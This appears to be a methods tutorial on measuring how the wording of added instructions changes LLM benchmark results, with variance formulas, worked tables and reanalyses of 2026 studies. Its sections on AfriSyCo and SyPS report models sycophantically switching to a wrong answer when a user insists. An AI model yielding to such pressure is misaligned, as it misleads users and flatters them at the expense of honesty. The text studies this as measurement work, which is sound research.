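1. Give a model the original instruction and the list of what must stay the same, and ask for about three times as many candidates as the experiment needs.
2. Use a program to reject obvious failures, such as a candidate without the number 100 or one containing "try" or "about".
3. Have two people compare each remaining candidate with the original, separately and before anyone has seen results, and settle their disagreements.
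4. Check on a few spare items that the model obeys each version.
5. Fix the exact texts before the main run.

A list of forbidden words helps but can't catch every change in what a prompt asks for. *AlienBench* (2026) tests the novelty of model outputs with a prompt about a creature on another planet. Its five handwritten paraphrases avoid words such as "extraterrestrial", which would explicitly ask for something unfamiliar, and "animal", which would narrow the category. But one paraphrase leaves out the instruction to imagine and asks only for a description. Comparing it with the original sentence reveals this change.

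Human reviewers can disagree about subtler changes. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) studied sycophancy in six African languages. Two native speakers of each language separately reviewed messages in which a simulated user names a wrong answer. They agreed on whether to accept or revise 29 of the 36 messages. Some disagreements concerned how certain a message sounded, or whether its wording hinted that the named answer was wrong. The team settled these disagreements before running the models.

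Fixing the texts in advance stops an experimenter from dropping versions that give awkward results. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, fixed the wording of 18 prompt variants before testing how added clauses affect the cost of coding agents. Nine main variants repeated the goal, the acceptance criteria and the test command word for word, so those parts couldn't cause the differences between them. A variant that only restated the task cost about the same as the original. This makes prompt length an unlikely explanation for the larger effects of other clauses, but it doesn't show that those clauses would have the same effects if reworded.

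### Checking that the model obeys each version

Models may follow one version of a request more often than another, as Zhan and colleagues found with exact word counts. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told Qwen3.5 models to give answers that conflict with the usual task, such as the opposite of a text's true sentiment. They wrote three versions of each instruction and measured how often a model still gave the ordinary answer, counting only the items it got right when asked normally.

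On a set of financial sentences, the model with 9 billion parameters disobeyed the added instruction 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the instruction's three versions. It must therefore have disobeyed one version less than 7% of the time and the other two about two thirds of the time or more. Under ordinary instructions, its accuracy on the same sentences was 94%, with a standard deviation of only 1.3 points across three wordings. Steady performance on a task does not guarantee that a model will obey every version of an added instruction.

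For a brevity request, the adherence check is the length of the output in each arm. Hakim's request shortened large models' median response by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' responses by only 15%. Since the request was identical, Hakim attributes this gap to differences in how models of different sizes respond to instructions. The gap also means we can't tell from the accuracy results whether large and small models react differently to the same amount of shortening.

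Other instructions need a different measure of adherence. Weinberger and Hozez used a judge that read the agents' reasoning without knowing which prompt they had received. When agents were told to develop several approaches, their reasoning contained about 3.5 more candidate strategies per run, so they had followed the instruction. When agents were told to think deeply, they wrote more than twice as much reasoning text, but the judge typically found no more hypotheses, pieces of evidence or checks, so a measure based on length would have counted the instruction as followed when the reasoning had only become longer.

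Suppose the median answer in the grid above has 250 words without the cap, about 90 under the first three versions, and 210 under the fourth. The fourth version's average change of zero is almost no evidence about short answers, because the model kept writing long ones. The developer can report the average change over all four versions, −2.5 points, which describes what happens when people request a cap in various ways. They can also report the average over the three versions that worked, −3.3 points, which is closer to the effect of shortening the answers. The developer has to decide what counts as working before seeing the accuracy results, or they could choose the versions that give the answer they prefer.

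Keeping only the individual answers that stayed under 100 words would cause the same bias as dropping unparsed outputs, because simple questions are the easiest to answer in so few words.

### Average, spread and worst case

Mizrahi and colleagues found that tiny edits to an instruction could have large and opposite effects on different models. When the instruction was to write a word without a given letter, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered Flan-T5 Large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5 XL's by 46. These are old, small models, and strict scoring may explain some of the differences, as it did in other studies of wording.

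They proposed different summaries for different purposes. If *s*ᵢ is a model's score under template *i*, and there are *k* templates, then

average performance = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₖ) / *k*

maximum performance = the largest *s*ᵢ

The average score across templates suits a model's developers, who don't know how people will phrase their requests. The maximum suits someone building a single application, who can search for the best template and use only that one. The two can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon and Vicuna models both reached 74% with their best templates but averaged 17% and 15%. A third measure, for choosing a model to power many applications, multiplies the maximum by 1 − (maximum − average), which penalises a model whose best score is far above its average.

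A study of side effects usually needs the average change, because the content question concerns the request in general. It should also report the spread, because a reader who saw only the average of −2.5 points might expect every wording of the cap to produce about that change. In the grid, the row averages run from −4 to 0, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points.

Comparing best-prompt scores can give the wrong sign for the cap's effect. The highest accuracy is 82% without the cap (base A) and 83% with it (the fourth version with base C). This suggests that the cap raises accuracy by a point, although it lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations. The capped maximum comes from twelve scores and the uncapped maximum from only three, so the capped one is more likely to be high by chance. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing a chosen template on new items, which would show whether its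 high score was due to chance.

The worst case matters when the person running the experiment won't control the wording. For example, a company may let thousands of customers write their own length limits, and one version that makes the model skip a safety warning could do serious harm even if the average effect is close to zero. The worst case also matters when users might deliberately search for a harmful wording. But the lowest of many noisy scores exaggerates the true worst case for the same reason that the highest exaggerates the best, so the −5 in the grid also needs a second run on new items.

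If running every combination costs too much, the experimenter can divide the wordings among the items. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for the OpenAI models by drawing a random paraphrase for each item and repeating the whole test 20 times. To measure a side effect this way, the experimenter must use the same base wording for a given item in both arms, so that only the added instruction differs. This estimates the average change with fewer runs, but it leaves few items for judging any one version.

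The original wording may not be typical, so it should count as one version among the others. The OpenAI models scored higher on the original instructions than on the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases. In *AlienBench*, one model scored 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with the five paraphrases. If all six wordings were equivalent, the original would still score lowest one time in six, so that result alone is weak evidence of a difference.

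### AfriSyCo: one design, three sets of wordings

Awuni and colleagues ran the same experiment in three wordings. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Swahili, Twi and Yoruba. When a model answered correctly, a follow-up message in English named a wrong answer. The message presented that answer either as a possibility or as correct, with or without a request to verify the question independently. They measured how often the model switched to the wrong answer, over 1,415 cases drawn from 100 underlying questions.

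The table gives the wording of each set, which Awuni and colleagues call a prompt family, and the average effects in percentage points.

| Family | Possible answer, then correct answer | Verification instruction | Effect of presenting it as correct | Effect of asking to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Candidate answer: …", "Correct answer: …" | "Verify the question independently before answering." | +42.5 | −13.8 |
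| Sentence | "A possible answer is …", "The correct answer is …" | "Check the question independently before answering." | +28.5 | −11.5 |
| Consider | "Consider … as the candidate answer.", "Treat … as the correct answer." | "Solve the question independently before answering." | +20.1 | −27.0 |

Each effect has the same direction in all three families, which is good evidence that neither depends on one phrase. The sizes differ a lot. The average effect of assertion is 30.4 points, with a 95% interval from 28.4 to 32.3. The Sentence family's estimate barely falls inside that interval, and the other two lie far outside it. The interval reflects only uncertainty from the choice of questions and treats the three wordings as fixed. When Awuni and colleagues also resampled the families, the interval widened to between 20.7 and 42.0.

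Some of this variation may come from differences in content rather than wording. "Treat … as the correct answer" tells the model what to assume, while "The correct answer is …" is a claim the model can reject. "Solve" arguably requires more work than "check", which might explain why the verification instruction had its largest effect in that family. A strict screen for equal demands could have rejected both sentences.

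The design also doesn't show which sentence made the difference, because each family changes the wording of both the claim and the verification instruction. Testing each of the three verification sentences with each of the three ways of naming the answer would have separated their effects, but would have taken nine combinations instead of three.

The verification instruction is itself an added instruction with a side effect. The next table shows the share of answers that switched to the wrong option, averaged over the three families.

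| | No verification instruction | Verification instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer presented as possible | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answer presented as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |
| Effect of presenting it as correct (from unrounded figures) | +20.5 points | +40.2 points |

Asking the model to verify lowered the error rate by 17.4 points on average but nearly doubled the effect of assertive phrasing. The instruction prevented many errors when the user merely suggested an answer and few when the user insisted, though it didn't make the models worse in either case. The effect of assertion also rises on the log-odds scale, from 0.9 to 1.7, so the lower starting error rate doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase appeared in every family, at between 16.5 and 22.7 points, so it varied much less with wording than the effect of assertion did.

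A researcher who included "verify independently" in the base prompt for every arm, as a harmless precaution, would measure an effect of assertion about twice as large as one who left it out.

In a separate test, Qwen3 8B switched to the wrong answer in 34 of 48 cases (70.8%) under one message in Twi, but in only 2 (4.2%) under a paraphrase of it. Chance can't explain the drop, and neither can unreadable answers, because the scorer could read all 48. Either the model is extremely sensitive to wording in Twi, or the paraphrase doesn't make the same claim with the same force. After a result like this, researchers should reread both messages closely before averaging their results.

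### What two or three paraphrases can establish

Many studies test one main wording thoroughly and add a small paraphrase check. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) measures how sycophancy changes when a user asks for reassurance, expresses distress or tells the model to judge independently. It also tests two paraphrases of each cue on some of the items from two datasets, one of statements with unsupported assumptions and the other of posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong.

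Of the three cues, the instruction to judge independently is the most like an ordinary added instruction. Its original wording lowered the rate of agreement with unsupported statements by 19.6 percentage points, and the two paraphrases lowered it by 18.2 on average. On the posts, the reductions were 4.2 and 2.9 points. The average effect of the paraphrases had the same sign as the effect of the original in five of the six combinations of cue and dataset. The exception was the effect of distress on agreement with unsupported statements, which went from −0.8 points to +1.4, but both values are so close to zero that the change of sign means little.

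Reporting only the average of two paraphrases hides any difference between them. The 2.9-point reduction could come from two similar effects or from one of 5.8 points and one of zero. Huang and colleagues present the check as a test of whether the effect has the same direction under similar wordings, and say it doesn't establish robustness to wording more broadly.

A small check is more informative when it compares the effect of wording with the effect under study. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, the study of simulated participants from the previous section, compared three wordings of one prompt design with four different designs. DeepSeek V3.2's score on one psychology study varied by up to 13.3 points across the wordings and 24.4 points across the designs. On another study, the ranges were 1.3 and 8.1 points.

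The effect of design may be much smaller than the larger pair of figures suggests. Each design had only one wording in the comparison, so the 24.4 points include wording effects. Four scores tend to spread more widely than three, and after adjusting for that, wording could account for about two fifths of the variance between the designs. Estimates from so few scores are very rough, but they make it risky to attribute the whole difference to design.

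*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a companion report, describes the same paraphrase check on the same two models and two psychology studies, but scores the results differently. It reports a largest wording effect of 8.8 points and calls this negligible next to differences of more than 32 points between designs. For DeepSeek V3.2, results on one study varied by 13.3 points in the other paper but by 4.1 in this one, while results on the second study varied by 1.3 points in the other paper and 8.8 in this one. Three wordings evidently don't give a stable estimate of how sensitive a score is to wording, and 8.8 points is larger than many of the side effects that people try to measure.

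Two or three paraphrases are enough to disprove a broad claim. If a carefully screened paraphrase reliably removes an effect, the effect doesn't hold for every wording of the request. Agreement between paraphrases is weaker evidence that the effect is general. If 30% of all acceptable wordings would remove the effect, three wordings drawn at random would still all show it 34% of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). When every paraphrase tested shows the effect, the 95% upper limit on the share of wordings that would remove it is 63% with three paraphrases and 78% with two.

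These limits apply when the wordings are drawn at random from all acceptable ones. Paraphrases by one person or one model tend to resemble each other, so they probably cover less of the range than a random draw would. Asking several people and models for candidates helps widen the coverage. The number of versions an experiment needs depends on how much their effects vary.

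## Calculating the effect and its uncertainty across wordings

An average over several versions of an instruction still needs a margin of error. The usual standard error includes only the variation from the choice of test items. If the result is supposed to hold for other wordings, the calculation also has to include variation from the choice of wordings.

### The fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about this mistake for half a century. In a 1973 paper, *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Herbert H. Clark criticised researchers who tested people on a small set of words, analysed the results as if those words were the whole language, and then drew conclusions about language in general.

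Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, describe the same habit in their own field. To measure attitudes to race, for example, researchers show participants photographs of particular Black and white people. These photographs are a sample of those the researchers could have used, but the analysis seldom accounts for that. The psychologist Katie Wolsiefer explains that the result therefore applies to new participants only if they see the same photographs, and that it may disappear with a different but comparable set.

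The remedy is to treat the stimuli as a random factor. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, an analysis of experiments on reasoning, explains that the levels of a random factor are a sample from a larger population about which the researcher wants to draw conclusions. A study of syllogisms, for instance, is usually meant to apply to syllogisms in general. If a factor is fixed, the researcher is interested only in the levels tested.

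The blog post *stimuli as fixed effect fallacy* (2012) notes that treating stimuli as fixed is sometimes correct. Anthropic's deployment question concerned two particular sentences, so their wording was a fixed factor and the ordinary standard error was appropriate. The content question concerns every way of making the request, so wording is a random factor.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure how often standard tests give false positives. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for the sampling of only participants or only items gave them at least ten times as often as intended. Tests that accounted for both were too conservative when the items or participants varied little.

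Some psychologists think careful design can make the correction unnecessary. Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, which comes from Raaijmakers and colleagues. If researchers match items across conditions or rotate them between conditions, differences between items can't be mistaken for an effect, and a test over participants is enough. An experiment on prompts already matches its test items almost perfectly, because every arm uses the same ones. But the wordings of the instruction appear only in the arms that contain it, so they can't be matched with anything in the base arm.

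### What pairing leaves behind

Pairing removes anything that shifts both arms' scores equally, such as a hard test item or a confusing base prompt, but it can't remove variation in the effect itself. If one version of a brevity request lowers scores by 6 points and another lowers them by 2, both figures are already paired differences, and they still differ by 4 points. In statistical terms, pairing removes random intercepts (differences in the starting level) and leaves random slopes (differences in the response to a treatment).

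Let *D*ᵢᵥ be the mark on item *i* with version *v* of the instruction, minus the mark on the same item without it. The equation from the first section, with a term added for items, becomes

*D*ᵢᵥ = *C* + *W*ᵥ + *A*ᵢ + *e*ᵢᵥ

As before, *C* is the content effect and *W*ᵥ is the wording effect of version *v*. *A*ᵢ is how much the instruction's effect on item *i* differs from the average. For example, brevity may ruin a long calculation but not affect a short one. The residual *e*ᵢᵥ is everything else, including most of the model's run-to-run noise.

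Call the standard deviations of these last three terms *t*, *a* and *r*. If the experimenter runs all *K* versions on the same *N* items and averages every *D*ᵢᵥ, the variance of the result is

Var = *t*²/*K* + *a*²/*N* + *r*²/(*NK*)

and its square root is the standard error. More versions shrink the first term, more items shrink the second, and either shrinks the third. No number of items shrinks *t*²/*K*.

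Noise in the base arm, which all *K* differences for an item share, belongs to the second term, so extra versions don't reduce it.

### A 4-point drop with one version and with ten

Suppose an instruction lowers accuracy by 4 points on 500 items, with *t* = 2 points, *a* = 20 points and *r* = 28 points. The values of *a* and *r* look large because the difference on a single item can only be −100, 0 or +100 points. Together they correspond to a flip rate of about 12%.

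| Calculation | *t*²/*K* | *a*²/*N* | *r*²/(*NK*) | Standard error | Size of the drop in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version, wording ignored | left out | 0.80 | 1.57 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| One version, wording counted | 4.00 | 0.80 | 1.57 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Ten versions | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The first two rows describe the same data. The drop is good evidence that this version of the request lowers accuracy (2.6 standard errors), but weak evidence that the request lowers accuracy in general (1.6 standard errors). An average drop of 4 points over ten versions would be strong evidence that it does.

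A single wording gives no information about *t*, so the experimenter can't do the calculation in the second row from that wording alone. The value of *t* has to come from a pilot or a guess.

A larger benchmark makes the mistake in the first row worse. Suppose the request has no effect on average, so *C* is zero. An experimenter who tests one randomly chosen version on 500 items and ignores wording will find a significant effect 23% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. With 5,000 items, this rises to 64%. Most of these findings would be real effects of the chosen sentence, but the experimenter would wrongly attribute them to the request.

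### Estimating the spread

The standard error for several versions takes four steps:

1. Calculate *D*ᵢᵥ for every item and version.
2. Average over the items to get one effect per version. Take the variance of these *K* effects and divide it by *K*.
3. Average over the versions to get one effect per item. Take the variance of these *N* effects and divide it by *N*.
4. Add the two results and take the square root.

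This slightly overstates the uncertainty, because both results include *r*²/(*NK*). In the example with ten versions, it gives a standard error of 1.23 points instead of 1.16.

A mixed model, which is a regression with both fixed and random factors, avoids the double counting. In R, the command is `lmer(difference ~ 1 + (1|item) + (1|version))`. The intercept is the estimate of *C*, and the output lists *t*, *a* and *r* as standard deviations. If the experiment also varies the base prompt, the model needs a term for that. Each additional source of variation that the claim should cover adds its own component to the variance.

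With few versions, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives intervals that are too narrow, because it is meant for cases where the spread across wordings is known. A spread estimated from three wordings may be too small or too large by luck. The *t*-distribution (unrelated to the *t* in the formula) allows for this with a larger multiplier, which is 4.30 for three versions, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

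For the 4-point drop, ten versions give a 95% interval from −6.6 to −1.4. Three versions give a standard error of 1.6 and an interval from −11.0 to +3.0. These multipliers are conservative because part of the uncertainty comes from the items, which are numerous. Satterthwaite's approximation accounts for this and narrows the three-version interval to between −8.5 and +0.5, which still includes zero.

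The same calculation weakens the result from the grid of length limits in the previous section. The grid's four versions had an average effect of −2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Dividing by √4 gives a standard error of 0.87, and the multiplier for four versions is 3.18. The interval runs from −5.3 to +0.3, even before counting the uncertainty from items.

Mixed-model software often estimates *t* as exactly zero when there are few versions. The true spread may be above zero but too small to distinguish from noise, so an experimenter who takes the estimate literally would again be ignoring the effect of wording.

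Predicting the effect for a new version requires a wider interval than estimating the average effect, because the new version has its own wording effect. The standard deviation for the prediction is √(*t*² + Var), or 2.3 points with ten versions. With an average drop of 4 points, the predicted effect for the next wording is between −9.2 and +1.2.

The spread also differs between behaviours. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers per prompt. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% in how many ideas the models gave. Five of the ten prompts added a strategy, such as a creative persona, so these shares don't measure wording alone. But they show why an experimenter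 can't estimate *t* for accuracy and reuse it for another behaviour, such as sycophancy.

### Wordings that share a bias

The formula treats the tested versions as random draws from all the wordings of interest. If the versions share a peculiarity, averaging won't remove its effect and the standard error won't include it.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, found an extreme case in robot control. OpenVLA's developers had fine-tuned the model on ten instructions, each with one fixed wording. In simulation, it succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the original wording and 47.6% with a paraphrase. Li and colleagues then queried the model with three paraphrases at every step and carried out the most central of the three actions. Success rose only to 53.2%, because all the paraphrases were unfamiliar to the model.

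A general-purpose language model is unlikely to depend so heavily on one wording. Paraphrases all from a single model cause a milder version of the problem, because their similarity makes *t* look too small.

### Messing's pilot and projection

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies this reasoning to scores, many of which depend on an LLM judge as well as on the items and the prompt. Its method adapts generalizability theory, which educational researchers use to decide how many questions and markers an exam needs.

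Messing's mixed model treats items and prompt wordings as random factors. It treats the sampling temperature and the language model as fixed, because researchers usually choose those deliberately. It also includes interactions between pairs of factors, such as a judge being unusually harsh on certain items.

The experimenter first runs a small pilot with every combination of the factors. Messing suggests at least 30 items, three wordings and five repeats, or about 450 calls to a model. Fitting the mixed model to the pilot gives the variance components, which are the variance that comes from each source. The experimenter can then predict the standard error of a proposed design by dividing each component by the number of items, wordings or judges in that design, and can compare designs before running one. Messing advises treating predictions from a pilot as accurate only to within 20% to 30%.

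In two applications, rating the safety of chatbot answers and rating political ideology, the conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the true uncertainty was two to three times what a conventional analysis would report. In the safety ratings, most of the missing uncertainty came from differences between judges, including their disagreements about particular items and their different reactions to wording. These differences made up 73% of the variance, while the average effect of the prompt's wording made up less than 0.5%. The 53% to 70% figure therefore shows the risk of relying on one judge rather than the size of the wording effect.

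On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, which needs no judge, all the terms involving prompts together explained only 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score, while differences between questions explained about 80%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

Messing's method therefore used its budget for new questions until it had used all 200 in the pool, and then for new wordings. With a large budget, its error was about half that of a test that ran every question under a single wording. Asking each question three times under the same wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of Messing's method, because repeating a question adds little information when most of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

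### Small effects on scores, larger effects on differences

The 2.7% figure describes the variance of a score, and the variance of a difference is made up differently. The figure therefore doesn't show that a study of side effects should also add items first.

Most of a score's variance comes from the difficulty of the questions. Pairing removes that variance, so the same spread across wordings makes up a larger share of what remains. Messing also varied the wording of the task and never added an instruction, so the 2.7% does not measure how much rewording a brevity request changes its effect.

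Wording can matter more for a comparison than for an average. In Messing's safety ratings, the average effect of wording was negligible, but the interaction between wording and judge made up 12.4% of the variance. Suppose that under one wording, judge X rates 95% of answers safe and judge Y rates 91% safe, and under another wording the figures are swapped. The average is 93% both times, but the difference between the judges goes from +4 points to −4. If the judges were instead two arms, one with an added instruction and one without, the wording would reverse the measured side effect without changing the average score.

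The share of variance due to prompts also depends on the size of the test. The 2.7% is for an average over many questions. With ten times as many questions, the variance that comes from them would shrink to about a tenth, and the prompts' share could rise to as much as 15% even though the wordings had the same effects. The 2.7% is compatible with the finding in *Brittlebench* that edits account for up to half of the variance, because that finding concerns single answers, where changes in opposite directions haven't yet cancelled out.

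A share can also change with the choice of comparison. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variance of a model's responses into parts due to what the user wants, how the user phrases it, and remaining uncertainty. They produced the different phrasings by translating prompts through several languages and back into English. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones generally had a greater share due to what the user wants. However, including more varied requests would reduce the share due to phrasing, even if the model reacted to phrasing as strongly as before. Someone measuring a side effect needs *t* in percentage points, which doesn't have this problem.

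Estimating *t* takes a bigger pilot than Messing's. With 30 items and *r* = 28, noise alone would give the measured effects of different versions a standard deviation of 5.1 points, enough to hide a true spread of 2. Even with about 200 items, the noise would be as large as that spread. Averaging repeated answers also helps, to the extent that *r* comes from run-to-run noise.

### Buying items or buying wordings

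The table compares five designs using the same values of *t*, *a* and *r*. The number of runs includes one answer per item in the base arm.

| Versions | Items | Which items each version gets | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | All 500 | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 500 | A different 50 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 500 | All 500 | 5,500 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 5,000 | All 5,000 | 10,000 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 5,000 | A different 500 | 10,000 | 0.8 |

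Dividing 500 items among ten versions takes no more runs than testing one version on all 500, and it reduces the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.7. Testing a single version on ten times as many items only reduces it to 2.1. An experimenter can run every version on every item if the benchmark is small, or divide the items among the versions if it is large.

Dividing the items also simplifies the analysis. Since no two versions share an item, the ten average effects are independent, and their standard deviation divided by √10 includes all three sources of variation. But with only 50 items each, every version's measured effect would have a standard error of almost 5 points from the items alone.

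PromptEval makes better use of such thin data. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), designed it to estimate a model's score under each of many prompt templates without running every template on every question. It first selects a small set of template-question pairs, balanced so that each template gets about the same number of questions and each question about the same number of templates. In its simplest form, it then fits the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

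P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵥ − δᵢ)))

Here θᵥ is how well template *v* works and δᵢ is how hard question *i* is. A template that happened to be tested on hard questions isn't penalised, because the model uses results from the other templates to estimate how hard those questions are. PromptEval estimates a template's full score by combining its actual results with the predicted probabilities for the questions it wasn't tested on.

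On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 templates with only as many evaluations as running two templates in full. The model answered only about 2% of the questions with each template. They suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th for what an inexperienced user might get.

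An experimenter could run PromptEval on 100 versions of an instruction and subtract the base score from each estimate. This is most useful for finding how bad the worst versions are, since dividing the items among the versions already gives a good estimate of the average. The simple Rasch model assumes that a better version raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, so it can't represent a version that harms long calculations but not short ones. Versions that stand out are therefore worth running on every item.

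### How small an effect the test can find

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result if an effect of a certain size is real. In a talk on study design, the psychologist Daniel Lakens cites estimates that the average power of psychology studies is around 50%, and blames this partly on researchers who choose sample sizes by rule of thumb.

For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest effect they could detect in their robot experiments. When they ran one model twice from the same 500 starting positions, 4% of the attempts had a different outcome. That gives a standard error of √(0.04/500), or 0.9 percentage points, and a smallest detectable effect of about 2.5 points. They report 2.6, probably because the 4% is rounded.

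An added instruction usually changes more answers than a rerun does. With the 12% flip rate in the worked example and 500 items, the smallest detectable effect for one particular version is 4.3 points. For the request in general, it is 7.1 points when testing one version, assuming that *t* is known, and about 3.3 points when testing ten.

With a single version, adding items can raise the power only up to a limit. Even with unlimited items, wording would leave a standard error of 2 points, so a true average effect of 4 points would be significant only about half the time.

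### Testing many side effects

An instruction could affect mathematics, coding, refusals, tone and much else, and each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. If an instruction has no side effects, 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold will produce at least one significant result 64% of the time.

Li and colleagues use Holm's correction, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold, and all the earlier ones count as significant.

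Suppose tests on five benchmarks give these results.

| Benchmark | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.004 | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Mathematics | 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Reading | 0.020 | 0.0167 | No |
| Science | 0.040 | 0.0250 | No |
| Law | 0.300 | 0.0500 | No |

Four of the five would have counted as side effects without the correction. The reading result could still be real, but it needs retesting on new items.

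The correction covers every test the experimenter ran, including unreported ones, but it can't fix p-values calculated without accounting for variation between wordings. If one unlucky wording makes a model stop reasoning too early, it may lower all five scores at once, and the agreement between benchmarks will look like strong evidence about the request itself.

### Claiming that there is no side effect

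Claiming that an instruction is harmless requires the equivalence test described earlier, with a standard error that includes wording. The simplest version checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the largest acceptable change in either direction. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%, one against a loss and one against a gain. Suppose the limit is 2 points and ten versions on 500 items give an average change of −0.5 with a standard error of 1.2. The interval then runs from about −2.5 to +1.5. Because it includes zero and extends below −2, the experimenter hasn't detected a side effect but can't rule out a loss of 2 points.

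Excluding one takes far more data. For an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero, the standard error must be at most 0.68 points. With *t* = 2, variation across wordings alone pushes the standard error above that limit unless there are at least nine versions. Ten versions would need about 7,100 items each, whereas 20 would need only about 1,640 each, less than half as many runs in total.

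Passing this test also doesn't show that the worst wordings are harmless. If the average effect were exactly zero and the spread across wordings were 2 points, about one wording in six would lower accuracy by 2 points or more. A company that has shown a request to be harmless on average should therefore still test the exact sentence it plans to ship.

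## Checking two published claims that added instructions lower accuracy

Researchers have reported that models do worse at a task when the prompt adds constraints their answers would have met anyway, and when it asks for structured output such as JSON. Under the checks described so far, both effects remain but are smaller or narrower than the main published figures.

### Constraints that the answer already met

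Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, asked whether an instruction can hurt a model that already does what it asks. Their measure, SustainScore, takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of tasks and keep only those it solves.
2. Turn each correct answer into five constraints that describe its length, keywords, style, method and structure.
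3. Add the five constraints to the task in random order and run the model again.
4. Report the share of tasks that the model still solves.

Programs extracted the length and keyword constraints, and Qwen3-32B wrote the other three. In one school maths problem, the constraints required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write at least 18 sentences, avoid the word "metal", use clear headings, and find each person's quantity before adding them up. The model correctly worked out that three people had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122.

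Qi and colleagues tested 21 models on maths, programming and questions that require combining several facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, still solving 96.7% of the maths problems, 92.6% of the programming tasks and 85.0% of the questions. The losses were largest in programming, where seven models kept less than 60% of their correct solutions and GLM-Z1-32B kept only 38.2%.

The design gives each task its own constraints and varies their phrasing, so the quirks of any single wording have little influence on the average, unlike in a test of one fixed sentence.

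Qi and colleagues checked 200 of the constraints by hand and found that 195 fit the original answer. With five constraints per task, an error rate of 2.5% would leave about 12% of tasks with at least one constraint that the original answer didn't meet. Most of these tasks would still be solvable, but the extra demand may explain part of the drop in accuracy. The method constraint could have the opposite effect, because it gives the model a hint by describing an approach that worked.

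### Why a score that starts at 100% tends to fall

If a model's answers vary between runs and we keep only the tasks it solved once, it will probably fail some of them when it tries again. In the earlier invented example, a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right and gets another 20 right half the time. On the first run it solves the 60 and, say, ten of the unstable ones. If it tries those 70 questions again, it will solve the 60 but only about five of the ten, which is 93% of the 70.

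The model hasn't got worse, because it would also solve about five of the ten unstable questions it missed the first time. SustainScore leaves out the missed questions, so it counts losses but not gains. This kind of decline is called regression to the mean.

How much this matters depends on the decoding settings. Qi and colleagues didn't include an exact rerun, but they set the temperature to 0, which switches off random sampling, so a rerun would probably have changed few answers. Even without random sampling, a harmless edit to the prompt can change answers the model was unsure of, and SustainScore counts those changes as losses. A fair comparison therefore needs to test a different, harmless edit on the same selected tasks.

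### Subtracting the rewording loss

Qi and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on the maths tasks with six models. They had a language model expand each problem to the length of the version with constraints by restating its content without adding to it. The table gives the percentage of previously solved problems that each model still solved. The last column is the difference between the other two.

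| Model | Reworded, no constraints | With constraints | Loss beyond rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

Qi and colleagues call the loss from rewording negligible and don't subtract it from the loss they measure with added constraints. But Qwen2.5-7B lost 7.3 points from rewording alone, compared with 13.5 from the constraints, so subtracting the rewording loss leaves about 6 points. Averaged over the six models, the loss from rewording alone was 5.4 points, about half the 10.6 points lost with the constraints.

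Chance is unlikely to explain the other half. If the test used all of the roughly 670 maths problems that Qwen2.5-7B had solved, the 6.2-point difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, even without pairing. The smallest difference, 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-14B, is about two standard errors.

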